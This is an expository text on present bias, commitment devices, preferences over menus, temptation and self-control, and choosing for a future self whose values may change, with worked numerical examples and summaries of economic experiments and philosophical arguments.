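Any other pattern of weights produces a reversal for some choice. For example, suppose a woman gives a day *s* days away a weight of 1/(1 + *s*), and can have 100 units of enjoyment on day 10 or 120 on day 11. On day 0, the first option is worth 100/11, or about 9.1, and the second is worth 120/12 = 10, so she plans to wait. She is indifferent on day 6 and prefers the first option from day 7 onwards. On day 10, the first option is worth 100 and the second is worth 60. If each day instead counted for 0.9 of the day before, she would always prefer to wait, because 0.9 × 120 = 108 is more than 100.

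A person can be consistent without being prudent. Someone who gives each day a tenth of the weight of the day before never breaks a plan, but all his plans are reckless. Strotz credited a Mr Thore with observing that an inconsistent spendthrift might behave more cautiously than someone who discounts steeply at a constant rate. In everyday talk, both people are "short-sighted", but the model distinguishes inconsistency from giving the future too little weight.

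### A bias towards today

Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed a simpler set of weights in 1968, and David Laibson used it in the 1990s to study saving. It is now the standard model of the Monday-morning problem. Its name is quasi-hyperbolic discounting, after the hyperbola that 1/(1 + *s*) traces. Seen from today, a stream of utilities is worth

u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

Here δ is a constant discount for each period of delay, and β is a further discount on everything after today. If β = 1, this is Strotz's consistent case. If β is less than 1, the person is present-biased. She gives the later of two neighbouring future days δ times the weight of the earlier one, but she gives tomorrow only βδ times the weight of today. Her ranking of options on two future days can therefore change only when the earlier day arrives.

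Let β = 0.5 and δ = 1, and suppose a person has a task that takes effort valued at −6 tomorrow and brings a benefit valued at 8 the day after. Today, the task is worth 0.5 × (−6 + 8) = +1, so she plans to do it. Tomorrow, the effort will be immediate and the benefit still a day away, so the task will be worth −6 + 0.5 × 8 = −2, and she won't do it.

These preferences leave her open to a simple money pump. She would pay a little today to book the task, and a little tomorrow to cancel it. As with the candidate and the dean, foresight protects her from these trades but doesn't get the task done, since she won't pay for a booking she knows she will cancel.

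A weaker bias than β = 0.5 can have such effects. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin describe a choice between seven hours of unpleasant work on 1 April and eight hours on 15 April. In February, virtually everyone would choose the seven hours. On 1 April, most people would be tempted to put the work off. With δ = 1, a person puts it off whenever 8β is less than 7, which means whenever β is below 0.875.

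### Naive and sophisticated agents

What someone does about her bias depends on whether she knows about it. Strotz described two strategies for someone who knows. She can precommit, by removing the options that would tempt her or by arranging a penalty for choosing them. If she can't precommit, she can plan consistently, which means choosing the best of the plans she will actually carry out. O'Donoghue and Rabin compare this sophisticated agent with a naive one, who has the same preferences but always believes that from tomorrow she will behave as if β were 1.

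In their main example, β = 0.5 and δ = 1. Someone has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that evening's film. The films get better each week, and she values them at 3, 5, 8 and 13. Her reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect her choice of date. Without present bias, she would write the report on the first Saturday, because she values that film least.

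The naive agent compares 3 now with 5 next week, which feels like 2.5, and goes to the cinema. She expects to write the report on the second Saturday. When that day comes, she compares 5 with half of 8, and on the third Saturday she compares 8 with half of 13. She puts off the report each time and ends up missing the best film.

We have to solve the sophisticated agent's problem backwards:

1. On the fourth Saturday, she would have no choice and would pay 13.
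2. On the third, writing would cost 8 and waiting would feel like 6.5, so she would wait.
3. On the second, she knows that if she waits she will wait again and pay 13. That feels like 6.5, and writing now costs 5, so she would write.
4. On the first, she knows that if she waits she will write next week. That feels like 2.5, and writing now costs 3, so she waits.

She writes the report on the second Saturday. She procrastinates for a week, but only because she can rely on herself to stop there.

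So far this agrees with the common-sense view that it is good to know one's weaknesses. But suppose she no longer has a report to write and has a coupon for just one of the four films. The numbers 3, 5, 8 and 13 are now rewards, which she enjoys immediately. A person without present bias would wait for the film worth 13.

The naive agent waits on the first two Saturdays because she expects to see the last film, and half of 13 is 6.5, which is more than 3 or 5. On the third Saturday she sees the film worth 8, since 8 is more than 6.5. The sophisticated agent knows that she would do the same on the third Saturday. Waiting on the second Saturday would therefore get her the film worth 8, which she would value at only 4, so she would see the film worth 5 instead. Waiting on the first Saturday would get her only that film, which she values at 2.5, so she sees the film worth 3.

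| | Saturday of the report, and its cost | Saturday of the coupon, and the film's value |
|---|---|---|
| No present bias | First, 3 | Fourth, 13 |
| Naive | Fourth, 13 | Third, 8 |
| Sophisticated | Second, 5 | First, 3 |

The sophisticated agent sees the worst film because she knows she will give in later and so has no reason to hold out now. The naive agent does better because she holds out for a film she will never see. The everyday idea of weakness of will does not suggest this result. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in any problem of this type, a sophisticated agent acts no later than a naive one with the same preferences, because knowing how she will behave makes waiting less attractive. Acting earlier helps her with chores but can hurt her with treats such as the film.

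They also prove that a very small bias can do great harm, to naive people when the costs are immediate and to sophisticated people when the rewards are. Suppose β = 0.9 and each week's film is 10% better than the one before for twenty weeks, so that the final film is worth about 6.1 times the first. Next week's film always feels worth 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 times this week's. The sophisticated agent knows she would take the film in week 19, and therefore in week 18, and so on back to week 1. She therefore takes the first film and gets 1, while the naive agent waits until week 19 and gets about 5.6. If the same numbers are the costs of a chore, the naive agent puts it off every week until the cost is 6.1, while the sophisticated agent does it in week 2 at a cost of 1.1.

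Sophistication can even make a present-biased person act too early. In another of their examples, a student must write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. The paper will be worth 12 if she writes it on Friday evening and 18 if she has a whole day, and the televised sport she would miss is worth 3 on Friday, 8 on Saturday and 13 on Sunday. Without present bias she would choose Saturday, for a net gain of 10. But with β = 0.5 she foresees that on Saturday she would put the paper off until Sunday, for a net gain of only 5, which feels like 2.5 on Friday. Writing it on Friday feels like −3 + 6 = 3, so she writes it then to avoid leaving it until Sunday. An observer who saw only her behaviour would think she was unusually conscientious.

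Foresight does not always change what a person does. The man on holiday would still spend $60 on the first day even if he knew that he would overspend on the second. With logarithmic utility, a given percentage change in the money he leaves for later matters equally to him however badly he will divide it, so knowing that he will overspend gives him no reason to leave more or less. To keep to his plan, he would need someone else to hold the third day's money.

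### Whose preferences count

To say that the bias harms someone, we have to decide which of her selves' preferences to judge by. Strotz thought this was as hard as weighing one person's interests against another's. He compared an individual over time to a family of brothers. The eldest always controls the income from an estate, and everyone knows that the eldest will die each year. Each head of the family favours himself and knows that his successor will do the same. Strotz concluded that, because there isn't one consumer, it makes no sense to leave the matter to "the" consumer's own judgement.

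Strotz did suggest letting Mr Smith bind himself to decisions about how to divide his money between years, if they took effect a couple of years later. Mr Smith is probably as good a judge as anyone of how to divide it between 1960 and 1970, as long as neither year is close. O'Donoghue and Rabin adopt a similar standard. They judge outcomes from an imagined period before the first one, in which the person has nothing to decide and weights all the other periods equally. One can object that this settles the dispute between selves in favour of the one who doesn't have to carry out the plan.

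The coupon example doesn't depend on that standard. On the first Saturday, the sophisticated agent would rather see the film worth 8 than the one worth 3, since the better film still feels worth 4 after discounting. Her selves on the second and third Saturdays would prefer it too. She still ends up seeing the film worth 3, because she has no way to commit herself to waiting.

### Do people pay to be tied to the mast?

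A person with consistent preferences has no reason to pay to remove her own future options unless doing so would change how other people act. A naive person has no reason to either, because she trusts herself to keep her plans. So economists have treated the purchase of a commitment as a sign that the buyer is present-biased and knows it. Strotz's evidence was mostly anecdotal. He took his academic salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although he could have used the interest, and he pointed to Christmas clubs, savings schemes that paid little interest and restricted withdrawals. He also noted that the US Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which suits people who are willing to commit themselves if the commitment takes effect later.

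In *Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (2006), Ashraf, Karlan and Yin worked with a rural bank in the Philippines to test a savings account that restricted withdrawals. It paid the same 4% interest as the bank's ordinary accounts, but clients could not withdraw their money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The only exceptions were a few emergencies, such as a stay in hospital. The economists randomly assigned 1,777 current and former clients to be offered the account, to get a visit encouraging them to save in ordinary accounts, or to be in a control group. The bank's staff made the offer to 710 people, and 202 of them (28%) accepted. Most of those who accepted also bought a locked money box that only the bank had the key to.

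After a year, average savings at the bank had risen by 411 pesos more in the group assigned to the offer than in the control group. This was only about $8, but roughly 80% of the average starting balance. The difference was significant only at the 10% level, and the gain over the group that got the encouraging visit was not statistically significant. A few large balances can swing such averages. When Ashraf and colleagues instead counted how many people had increased their savings at all, the offer raised the proportion by about 10 percentage points compared with the control group and 6 compared with the visit group, and both differences were significant. But half of the new accounts never held more than the opening deposit of 100 pesos.

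Before the offer, interviewers had tested clients for the preferences that Strotz described. They asked whether clients would prefer 200 pesos now or 300 in a month, and then 200 pesos in six months or 300 in seven. About 27.5% were more patient about the later pair, as present bias predicts. However, 19.8% were more patient about the earlier pair, which the economists attributed mostly to noise. If noise produced reversals equally often in both directions, it would account for most of the apparent present bias too. Women who showed the predicted reversal were 16 percentage points more likely than other women to open the locked account, again significant only at the 10% level. Among men the difference was under 5 points and not significant.

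Answers to these questions may depend on the calendar date as well as on how far away it is, a distinction Strotz drew. A client who is short of money this month may want 200 pesos now but be willing to wait in six months' time. Both answers are true, and she will never change her mind. Ashraf and colleagues checked for this by asking which months brought in little income, and found that the answers didn't predict present-biased reversals. Their results also fit theories in which resisting temptation is unpleasant, so a person may want fewer options even if she would never have given in.

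Some clients may have wanted to keep the money from their families rather than from themselves. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that married women with little bargaining power at home spent 1,457 pesos more on goods such as sewing machines and kitchen appliances when they were offered the account. But if husbands were the main reason for opening an account, one would expect married women to be more likely than single women to open one, and they were not.

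### Buying opposite commitments

A later experiment makes it harder to treat choosing a commitment as a sign of self-knowledge. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) offered 1,248 members of an American gym a choice between an unconditional $80 and $80 only if they went to the gym at least 12 times in the next four weeks. The conditional payment has no financial advantage, since someone with the unconditional $80 can also go 12 times and keep the money. Yet 49% chose it. The share was 64% when the condition was 8 visits and 32% when it was 16. People randomly given the 12-visit condition made about 3.5 more visits than they would have made otherwise.

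The same people could also choose to receive $80 only if they went *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 times. Between 27% and 34% took each of these offers. In the published version, Carrera and colleagues (2021) report that about half of those who committed to going more also committed to going less. Someone might sensibly want either commitment, but no plan requires both at least 12 visits and fewer than 12. The economists found no sign that people had confused the two offers or stopped paying attention. They think that many people misjudge what such contracts are worth because it is hard to work out, and that those who overvalue one kind tend to overvalue the other.

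Even so, the experiment found evidence of present bias when it measured it in a different way. Suppose someone expects to go to the gym 8 times. If she cares only about the money, a small bonus of $1 per visit should be worth about $8 to her. If she would pay more than that, she must also value being made to go more often. On average, participants valued each extra visit that a bonus would cause at between $1.78 and $3.00. They wanted help changing their behaviour, but the people who wanted it most by this measure were no more likely to choose the contracts.

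People may also commit themselves because doing so strengthens their motivation, not only because they fear giving in. In the laboratory study *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants often gave up the chance to choose an easier or quicker option later. A model in which they sought this extra motivation fitted their choices better than one in which they were guarding against a failure of willpower.

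### A little self-knowledge

Carrera and colleagues estimate that their participants had an average β of 0.55 but believed it to be 0.84. On average, then, they fell between the naive and the sophisticated agent, and a person in that position can choose too small a penalty. Suppose a task takes 6 units of effort and brings 7 units of benefit the next day. A person with these averages expects to value doing the task at −6 + 0.84 × 7 = −0.12 when the time comes, so an immediate fine of 1 for skipping it seems more than enough. She will actually value it at −6 + 0.55 × 7 = −2.15, so she will skip the task and pay the fine. A fully naive person would have seen no need for a fine, and a fully sophisticated one would have set it above 2.15.

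Something like this seems to have happened with another savings account in the Philippines. *When Commitment Fails* (John, 2020) describes low-income clients who chose their own instalment schedule and the penalty for missing a payment. The offer raised average savings at the bank considerably, yet 55% of those who signed up defaulted and lost money, possibly because they had set the penalties too low.

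The gym experiment also tested whether people who learn more about their own weakness want more commitment. Some participants learned how often they had gone in the past and that members tended to overestimate their future visits. This lowered the average β they attributed to themselves from 0.86 to 0.78 and made them value the bonuses' effect on their behaviour more, but it made them *less* likely to choose the contracts for going more.

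The explanation is uncertainty. A person who thinks she has a 95% chance of making 12 visits expects the condition to cost her 5% of $80, or $4, and she may think the extra exercise is worth that. If she learns that her chance is nearer 70%, the expected cost rises to $24. Illness, work and bad weather can keep anyone away, and the penalty is the same as for laziness. Strotz had already used uncertainty to explain why people don't commit themselves more often. They don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have, so they will also pay to keep their options open.

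On Carrera and colleagues' estimates, people who accepted the contracts for 8, 12 and 16 visits were worse off on average by the equivalent of about $8, $19 and $11, respectively. Many missed the target and lost the $80. Others reached it by putting off visits and then making too many in the last days. These figures depend on the quasi-hyperbolic model and on judging people by their long-run preferences. The forfeited money could also still benefit someone else. But a plain subsidy for each visit, offered to everyone, would have raised attendance by the same amount more efficiently.

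Some commitments turn out better. Innovations for Poverty Action's *Do You Know Your Future Self?* (2022), which compares several such studies, describes one in which workers who had set themselves targets met them 97% of the time. They seem to have used the contracts to stop themselves going home early, not to achieve more than usual.

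## Choosing which options to have later

People advise one another to keep their options open, but also not to keep biscuits in the house. Together, these make sense only if an extra option can sometimes help and sometimes do harm. Someone who always knew what she would want, and always chose it, could ignore both pieces of advice. If she preferred steak to fish, a restaurant that served both would be worth exactly as much to her as one that served only steak.

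We can express both attitudes by ranking menus instead of single options. A menu is the set of options from which an agent will choose later. For example, she books a restaurant in the morning and orders one of its dishes in the evening. Someone who wants to keep her options open has the preferences {steak, fish} ≻ {steak} and {steak, fish} ≻ {fish}. Someone who wants no biscuits in the house has the preference {fruit} ≻ {fruit, biscuits}. These preferences concern what she would choose in the morning, so an observer can check them before she orders dinner.

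### Uncertain tastes

The economist David Kreps used menus to study agents for whom extra options never do harm. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, assumed that the agent has a complete and transitive ranking of all menus that can be made from a finite list of items. He added two axioms:

- **Flexibility never hurts.** A menu is at least as good as any shorter menu made by removing items from it.
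- **Useless additions stay useless.** If adding pasta to {steak} makes no difference, then adding pasta to {steak, fish} makes no difference either.

He proved that a ranking satisfies these conditions exactly when it fits the following formula, in which *s* stands for a possible future taste and U(*b*, *s*) for the utility of item *b* according to that taste:

V(menu) = the sum, over all tastes *s*, of the highest U(*b*, *s*) on the menu

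For example, suppose a woman doesn't know how hungry she will be this evening.

| | Steak | Fish | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hungry | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Not very hungry | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 13 | 11 | 17 |

So {steak} is worth 13, {fish} is worth 11 and {steak, fish} is worth 17. Adding fish to {steak} raises its value by 4, all from evenings when she isn't very hungry. Adding up the rows treats the two tastes as equally likely.

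The axioms don't mention tastes, uncertainty or hunger, but one way to prove the theorem is to invent a taste for each menu M that gives a positive number to every item that would improve M and 0 to everything else. Only fish would improve {steak}, so the taste invented for {steak} wants only fish, and the taste invented for {fish} wants only steak. If the first taste gives fish a value of 1 and the second gives steak a value of 2, then {fish} is worth 1, {steak} is worth 2 and {steak, fish} is worth 3, which is the same ranking as before. With more items, worse menus need larger numbers, but suitable numbers always exist. The axiom about useless additions ensures that if no single item on another menu would improve M, adding all of them wouldn't either.

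This proof should make us cautious about saying that the theorem discovers the woman's future selves. It shows that some set of tastes fits her ranking, but the tastes it builds need not resemble any mood she will ever be in. Her ranking may also fit several sets of tastes. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, give an example that we can adapt to someone who always prefers a longer menu, whatever is on it. Suppose there are three dishes: steak, fish and pasta. In one account of her ranking, she has three possible tastes, each with a different favourite dish that is worth 2, while the other two dishes are worth 1 each. Menus of one, two and three dishes are then worth 4, 5 and 6. In another account, her possible tastes are these:

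| | Worth 2 | Worth 1 | Worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste for steak | Steak | Pasta | Fish |
| Taste for fish | Fish | Steak | Pasta |
| Taste for pasta | Pasta | Fish | Steak |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are now worth 3, 5 and 6. The two accounts rank every pair of menus the same way, but they share no tastes, because every taste in the first account has a tie and none in the second does.

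### What lotteries add

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini solved this problem by allowing lotteries on the menu. Suppose a menu offers steak or a coin toss between fish and pasta, and the restaurant considers adding a coin toss between steak and fish. In the first account, the addition is useless to the woman. With a taste for steak, she would rather have steak for certain; with a taste for fish, she gets 1.5 from either coin toss; and with a taste for pasta, she prefers the old one. The menu is worth 5 with or without the addition. In the second account, with a taste for fish, she gets only 1 from steak or the old coin toss but 1.5 from the new one, so the value of the menu rises from 4.5 to 5. Asking her whether she cares about the addition therefore rules out at least one of the accounts.

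Their main theorem generalises this test. Suppose an agent's ranking of menus is complete, transitive and continuous, she isn't indifferent between all menus, and she doesn't care whether she may toss coins to choose between the items on a menu. Then we can describe her by a set of tastes, each of which ranks lotteries by expected utility, and a rule for combining the highest utilities that each taste assigns to any item on a menu. If a finite set of such tastes fits her ranking, it is the only one that does.

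The idea behind the proof is geometrical. We can draw lotteries over three dishes as points in a triangle, where a taste that follows expected utility has straight indifference lines. We can then bound a menu with one such line for each taste that appears in either of two rival accounts of an agent. Removing one line adds lotteries that improve on the original menu only according to that line's taste. If only one account includes that taste, the two accounts imply different choices between some pair of menus like these, so they can't both describe the same agent.

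The combining rule can take forms other than addition, but it is addition if the ranking also satisfies a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's independence axiom and a stronger form of continuity than in the original paper. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues (2007) added the stronger condition in a correction, after finding examples in which the published axioms were insufficient.

Even with lotteries, we can't infer from the ranking how likely the agent thinks each taste is. Suppose she thinks there is a 1/2 chance that she will be very hungry, in which case steak will be worth 10 and fish 4. This taste adds 5 to the expected value of a menu that includes steak, and 2 to one that includes fish but not steak. A 1/5 chance of a hunger that makes steak worth 25 and fish 10 would add the same amounts, so her choice of restaurant would be the same in either case.

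To separate how likely a taste is from how strong it is, we need something to compare across tastes. Dekel and colleagues suggest using money, which works if the agent's attitude to money stays the same whatever she feels like eating. Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, lets her choice of menu depend on outside information, such as a weather forecast. Ahn and Sarver (2013) instead combine her ranking of menus with what she later chooses from them. If she orders steak half the time, and she foresaw this correctly, then a 1/5 chance of a strong craving for steak can't explain her ranking.

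### The price of resisting

Dekel and colleagues also dropped the assumption that flexibility never hurts. In their additive formula, some tastes can count negatively, so the better the available options could satisfy such a taste, the worse off the agent is. The formula therefore covers the biscuits as well as the steak and fish. The simplest case, with one taste that counts positively and one that counts negatively, is a theory of temptation.

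Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, arrived at it by adding one axiom to completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. They called it set betweenness:

If A ≽ B, then A ≽ A ∪ B ≽ B

Here A ∪ B is the menu with everything from both A and B. The axiom follows from a simple model of temptation where an option the agent doesn't choose can only hurt her, and only the most tempting option on the menu hurts. Suppose that from the combined menu she would choose something in A, while the most tempting option is in B. With A alone, she could make the same choice and face less temptation, so A is at least as good as A ∪ B. With A ∪ B, she could choose whatever she would have chosen from B and face no more temptation than she would with B alone, so A ∪ B is at least as good as B.

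Gul and Pesendorfer proved that a ranking satisfies the axioms exactly when there are two utility functions, *u* and *v*, such that the value of a menu A is

U(A) = max(*u* + *v*) − max *v*

where each maximum is over the items in A. The function *u* measures how good an item is if nothing else is available, and *v* measures how tempting it is. Let salad have *u* = 5 and *v* = 0, and let a burger have *u* = 1 and *v* = 3.

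| Menu | Highest *u* + *v* | Highest *v* | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| {salad} | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| {salad, burger} | 5 (from the salad) | 3 (from the burger) | 2 |
| {burger} | 4 | 3 | 1 |

At a restaurant that serves both, she eats the salad, because its *u* + *v* is 5 and the burger's is 4. But resisting the burger leaves her worse off by 3 than if it were not on the menu. If the burger were more tempting, this loss would grow until the burger's *v* reached 4. Beyond that point she would eat the burger, and the menu would be worth 1 however tempting the burger became. She therefore never loses more by resisting a temptation than she would by giving in.

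We can measure how much the burger's presence lowers the menu's value with a lottery, as we did for the value of a trip to Bangkok. Suppose she is indifferent between a restaurant that serves both dishes and one that gives her salad with probability 1/4 and a burger otherwise. The menu with both is then worth 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2. Adding the burger to a salad-only menu therefore lowers its value by three quarters of the difference between salad-only and burger-only menus. Apart from a few special cases, her ranking of menus determines both *u* and *v*, up to a shared unit and a zero for each.

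An observer who saw only her lunch would not notice a problem, because she ordered the salad, which is also what she wanted in the morning. The problem shows in her choice of restaurant, where she would give up nearly 3 units of utility to keep a burger off the menu, even though she wasn't going to eat it. The present-biased agent of the previous section would never do this. That agent cares only about what she ends up eating, so for her the menu with both dishes must be exactly as good as {salad} or exactly as good as {burger}.

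The difference matters when someone asks whether a restriction does any good. Strotz found it hard to say, because the restriction helps one self at another's expense. Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has a single ranking that doesn't change between morning and lunch, and by that ranking she is better off without the burger. A ban on smoking in public places might likewise benefit people who have already quit, by making it easier for them not to start again. Economists who counted only the people who quit because of the ban would miss this benefit.

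The theory's treatment of small chances is less plausible. By the independence axiom, resisting a lottery with a 1/2 chance of a burger and a 1/2 chance of salad takes exactly half as much self-control as resisting a burger, and resisting a 1/100 chance of a burger takes a hundredth as much. Gul and Pesendorfer defend the axiom by assuming that the agent doesn't care whether the lottery is resolved before or after she chooses. This is reasonable for someone deciding calmly between investments, but less obviously so for someone who can smell the burger, since a certain burger on the table may tempt her in a way that a lottery ticket for one doesn't.

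### One ranking, several explanations

The formula vividly describes someone struggling to resist a burger, but her ranking is only {salad} ≻ {salad, burger} ≻ {burger}, which other kinds of people could share, even with the same numbers.

Suppose instead that she never resists temptation. On one day in four the burger doesn't tempt her and she eats the salad, and on the other three she eats the burger. The menu with both dishes is then worth 1/4 × 5 + 3/4 × 1 = 2, the same as before, so her choice of restaurant doesn't show whether she always resists or usually gives in. Eddie Dekel and Barton Lipman proved in 2012 that any ranking of menus that fits Gul and Pesendorfer's formula also fits someone who never resists temptation but is unsure what will tempt her.

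Or perhaps the burger doesn't tempt her and she just dislikes making decisions. If having to choose between two dishes makes lunch worth 3 units less to her, she will again value the menus at 5, 2 and 1. Here we could learn which explanation is right by offering more menus. Adding a dull soup to {salad} would make the menu worse for someone who dislikes making decisions, but not for someone whose only problem is temptation.

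Kreps's theorem has the same difficulty. The woman who prefers longer menus may be unsure of her future tastes, or she may simply enjoy having a choice. Dekel and colleagues were mainly interested in a third possibility, that she knows something may happen to change her mind but can't say what. Savage's theory can't describe her unless we first list everything that might happen, whereas here we derive her possible tastes from her ranking of menus. Dekel and colleagues take no position on whether she actually imagines these tastes or only behaves as if she did.

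Some people who do struggle with temptation violate set betweenness. Dekel and colleagues imagine someone who may crave something sweet or something salty, but doesn't know which. Suppose a healthy snack is worth 5 to her and an unhealthy one 1, each craving is equally likely, and she gives in whenever the snack she craves is available. If she has the healthy snack and a sweet one, she will eat the healthy one half the time, for an average of 3. The same is true if she has the healthy snack and a salty one. But if she has all three, she will always give in and get only 1. The combined menu is therefore worse than either of the others, which set betweenness rules out. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) argues that the axiom excludes plausible forms of temptation. Gul and Pesendorfer had acknowledged such cases and set them aside to keep their theory close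 to the standard one.

### An experiment with gossip

To find out whether people will give something up to avoid temptations they would resist, a researcher has to see what they do when they face the temptation anyway. This is difficult outside a laboratory, because someone who keeps no biscuits in the house never gets the chance to resist them. Toussaert (2018), in *Eliciting Temptation and Self-Control Through Menu Choices*, designed an experiment with 120 subjects at New York University to get around this problem.

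The experiment used gossip as the temptation. Each subject wrote down a strange event from their own life, and an assistant picked the most entertaining story. The experimenter opened the envelope containing the story in front of everyone, glanced at it and expressed surprise. The subjects then learned that they would have to watch a four-digit number that changed every second, for 45 minutes in most sessions. Five times, without warning, the computer would ask them for the last number they had seen, and each correct answer would earn them $2. They might also get to read the story during the task, but anyone who read it would be paid for only four of the five answers.

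Before the task, the subjects ranked three menus. One blocked the story, one guaranteed it, and the "open" menu let them decide during the task. Each subject had a 50% chance of getting the open menu regardless of their ranking. Otherwise, a subject with a strict ranking had a 50% chance of getting their first choice, 30% their second and 20% their third, so it was in the subjects' interest to rank the menus honestly. A subject who most wanted the story blocked, and ranked the open menu second, still had a 65% chance of having to decide.

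| Ranking, from best to worst | Share of subjects |
|---|---|
| Blocked, open, guaranteed | 35.8% |
| Open, blocked, guaranteed | 20.8% |
| Open first, with any other order of the rest | 13.3% |
| Blocked and open equal, then guaranteed | 9.2% |
| Blocked, guaranteed, open | 6.7% |
| Guaranteed, open, blocked | 4.2% |
| Any other ranking | 10.0% |

The most common ranking is the one that Gul and Pesendorfer associate with self-control. There are 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so subjects who ranked the menus at random would have produced it 7.7% of the time. Toussaert also asked subjects how much money, or how many extra minutes of the task, they would give up to get a menu they had ranked higher. Between 23% and 36% of subjects count as self-control types, depending on how strictly she classifies them. Only 2.5% ranked the menu that blocks the story first and the other two equally,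 as standard models of present bias predict for someone who wants a commitment.

The ranking alone would also fit people who expected to give in some of the time. Toussaert therefore asked subjects how likely they were to read the story if they could, and paid them for correctly guessing what someone with the same ranking would do. Nearly all the self-control types predicted that they would resist. Among those who got the open menu, only one read the story, compared with over 20% of the other subjects. This is good evidence that the self-control types were not merely unsure of themselves.

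The experiment is weaker evidence that resisting was unpleasant. Subjects did worse at the task when they had the open menu, which Toussaert takes to suggest that self-control is a burden. But the open menu also put a box on the screen for entering the code that revealed the story, and this could have distracted someone who wasn't tempted. A person who expected to be distracted, or who disliked still having a decision to make, might also have ranked the menus the same way and left the story unread.

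At least two in five subjects violated set betweenness, so they didn't fit Gul and Pesendorfer's theory. About 34% liked the open menu best, which Kreps's axioms allow. Another 7% liked it least, perhaps because they would have felt guilty about reading the story when they could have refused. The more general formula, which allows any number of positive and negative tastes, can fit all of these subjects. But it can fit any strict ranking of the three menus, so no such ranking could have counted against it.

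## Deciding for a self with different values

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade with age. He therefore signs a document that will automatically give the land away, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks.

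Ulysses will be glad of the ropes once his ship has passed the Sirens, but the older landowner might believe, calmly and for the rest of his life, that he was foolish to sign. His preferences and those of his younger self could each be consistent, even though the two want different things.

A person can change plans without changing values. If the young man gave up his plan because he learned that moneylenders would soon take the land from the peasants, he would still want to help them but would have new information about how. If he kept his ideals but couldn't bring himself to sign, that would be weakness of will. If his family became poor and he kept the land to feed them, his circumstances would have changed, and his younger self might agree with the decision. But Parfit's landowner may know everything the young man knew, face the situation the young man expected, and want to keep the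 land without feeling that he is giving in to anything.

### Where expected utility stops

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, illustrates the problem with a woman called Aneri, who can either train as a police officer or become a conservation officer for her local council. At the moment she values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and police work leaves very little, so conservation suits her better. But people's values tend to adapt to their jobs. If she joins the police, she expects to value conformity much more, and police work will then suit her well. These are the invented utilities that Pettigrew gives her:

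| | Police work | Conservation work |
|---|---|---|
| Aneri now | 3 | 5 |
| Aneri later, if she joins the police | 10 | 1 |
| Aneri later, if she works in conservation | 3 | 5 |

Suppose she is certain that she will get whichever job she chooses and that her values will develop as the table shows. She has no probabilities to estimate, but she still can't calculate an expected utility, because the formula takes only one utility function. Conservation scores higher in the first row, and the police in the second. Both sets of preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, so their theorem supplies a utility function for each self, but it gives no rule for choosing between them. She also can't put off the decision until she knows which values she will end up with, because that depends on which job she takes.

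### Experiences that teach and experiences that change

The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses choices like this in *Transformative Experience* (2014), using becoming a parent as one of her main examples. An experience is epistemically transformative if it teaches someone something she could not have learned without having it, such as what it is like to have a child. It is personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. Having a child may do both, but Pettigrew's 2014 blog post *L. A. Paul on transformative experience and decision theory II* points out that an experience can change someone's utilities without teaching her anything new. Emigration may change people in this way. Pettigrew's short essay *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021) mentions research by the psychologist Anat Bardi suggesting that emigrants' values shift towards those of the society they join.

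If someone merely doesn't know how much she would value being a parent, she can treat her own utility as another uncertain quantity. Suppose 10% of parents value it at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If she knows nothing else, her expected utility for becoming a parent is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. Paul objects that this amounts to deferring to other people's utilities on a very personal matter. Pettigrew agrees that she shouldn't simply copy the average. For example, if she is more anxious than most people and thinks anxious people experience parenthood differently, she should adjust her estimate. But he thinks the adjusted estimate can be reasonable enough to act on.

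Better estimates don't help Aneri. She already knows how much each self would value each job, but not which self's values to use in choosing.

### Looking for a single utility function

Perhaps her values don't change. Someone who likes lemon sorbet on Mondays and dark chocolate ice cream on Fridays should order chocolate for Friday, even if he has to order it on Monday. He wants to enjoy his ice cream all week, and only the flavour he enjoys changes. Pettigrew accepts this account of tastes. He once told his brother, who hated broccoli, that he might learn to like it. His brother answered that he didn't want to like it, because then he would eat it, and he hated it. He was overlooking that he would enjoy broccoli by then.

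It is harder to say what Aneri wants all along. The most natural answer is that she wants to have, at each moment, whatever she prefers then. On that answer, she has to join the police, because she would end up with 10 there and only 5 in conservation. She would also have to accept any change of values, however drastic, that left her even slightly better satisfied. Pettigrew doubts that someone so willing to be changed really values anything now.

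He also describes a writer, Chinara, who longs to have written a novel but sees little value in half-written ones. She expects that once she finishes the book, she will no longer care much about having written it. At no moment would she have what she then wanted, so by this rule she shouldn't write the book. Yet it seems rational for her to write it. One can reply that each self should judge the whole life, not only her own moment in it. Chinara's years of longing would then count in favour of a life in which she finishes a novel. Pettigrew doesn't object to this reply, because it turns the theory into a version of his own, in which every self counts equally.

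Another approach, close to one that the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed, is to ask which values a person would like to have. This works for a man who takes everything seriously and wishes he cared a little more for frivolity. He should spend time with a friend whose balance he admires and let her influence him. But these higher-order preferences can change too. A woman who doesn't want children may be glad that she doesn't want them, and if she became a parent, she might be just as glad to want them. She would have to decide which of these attitudes should count, which is the original problem again.

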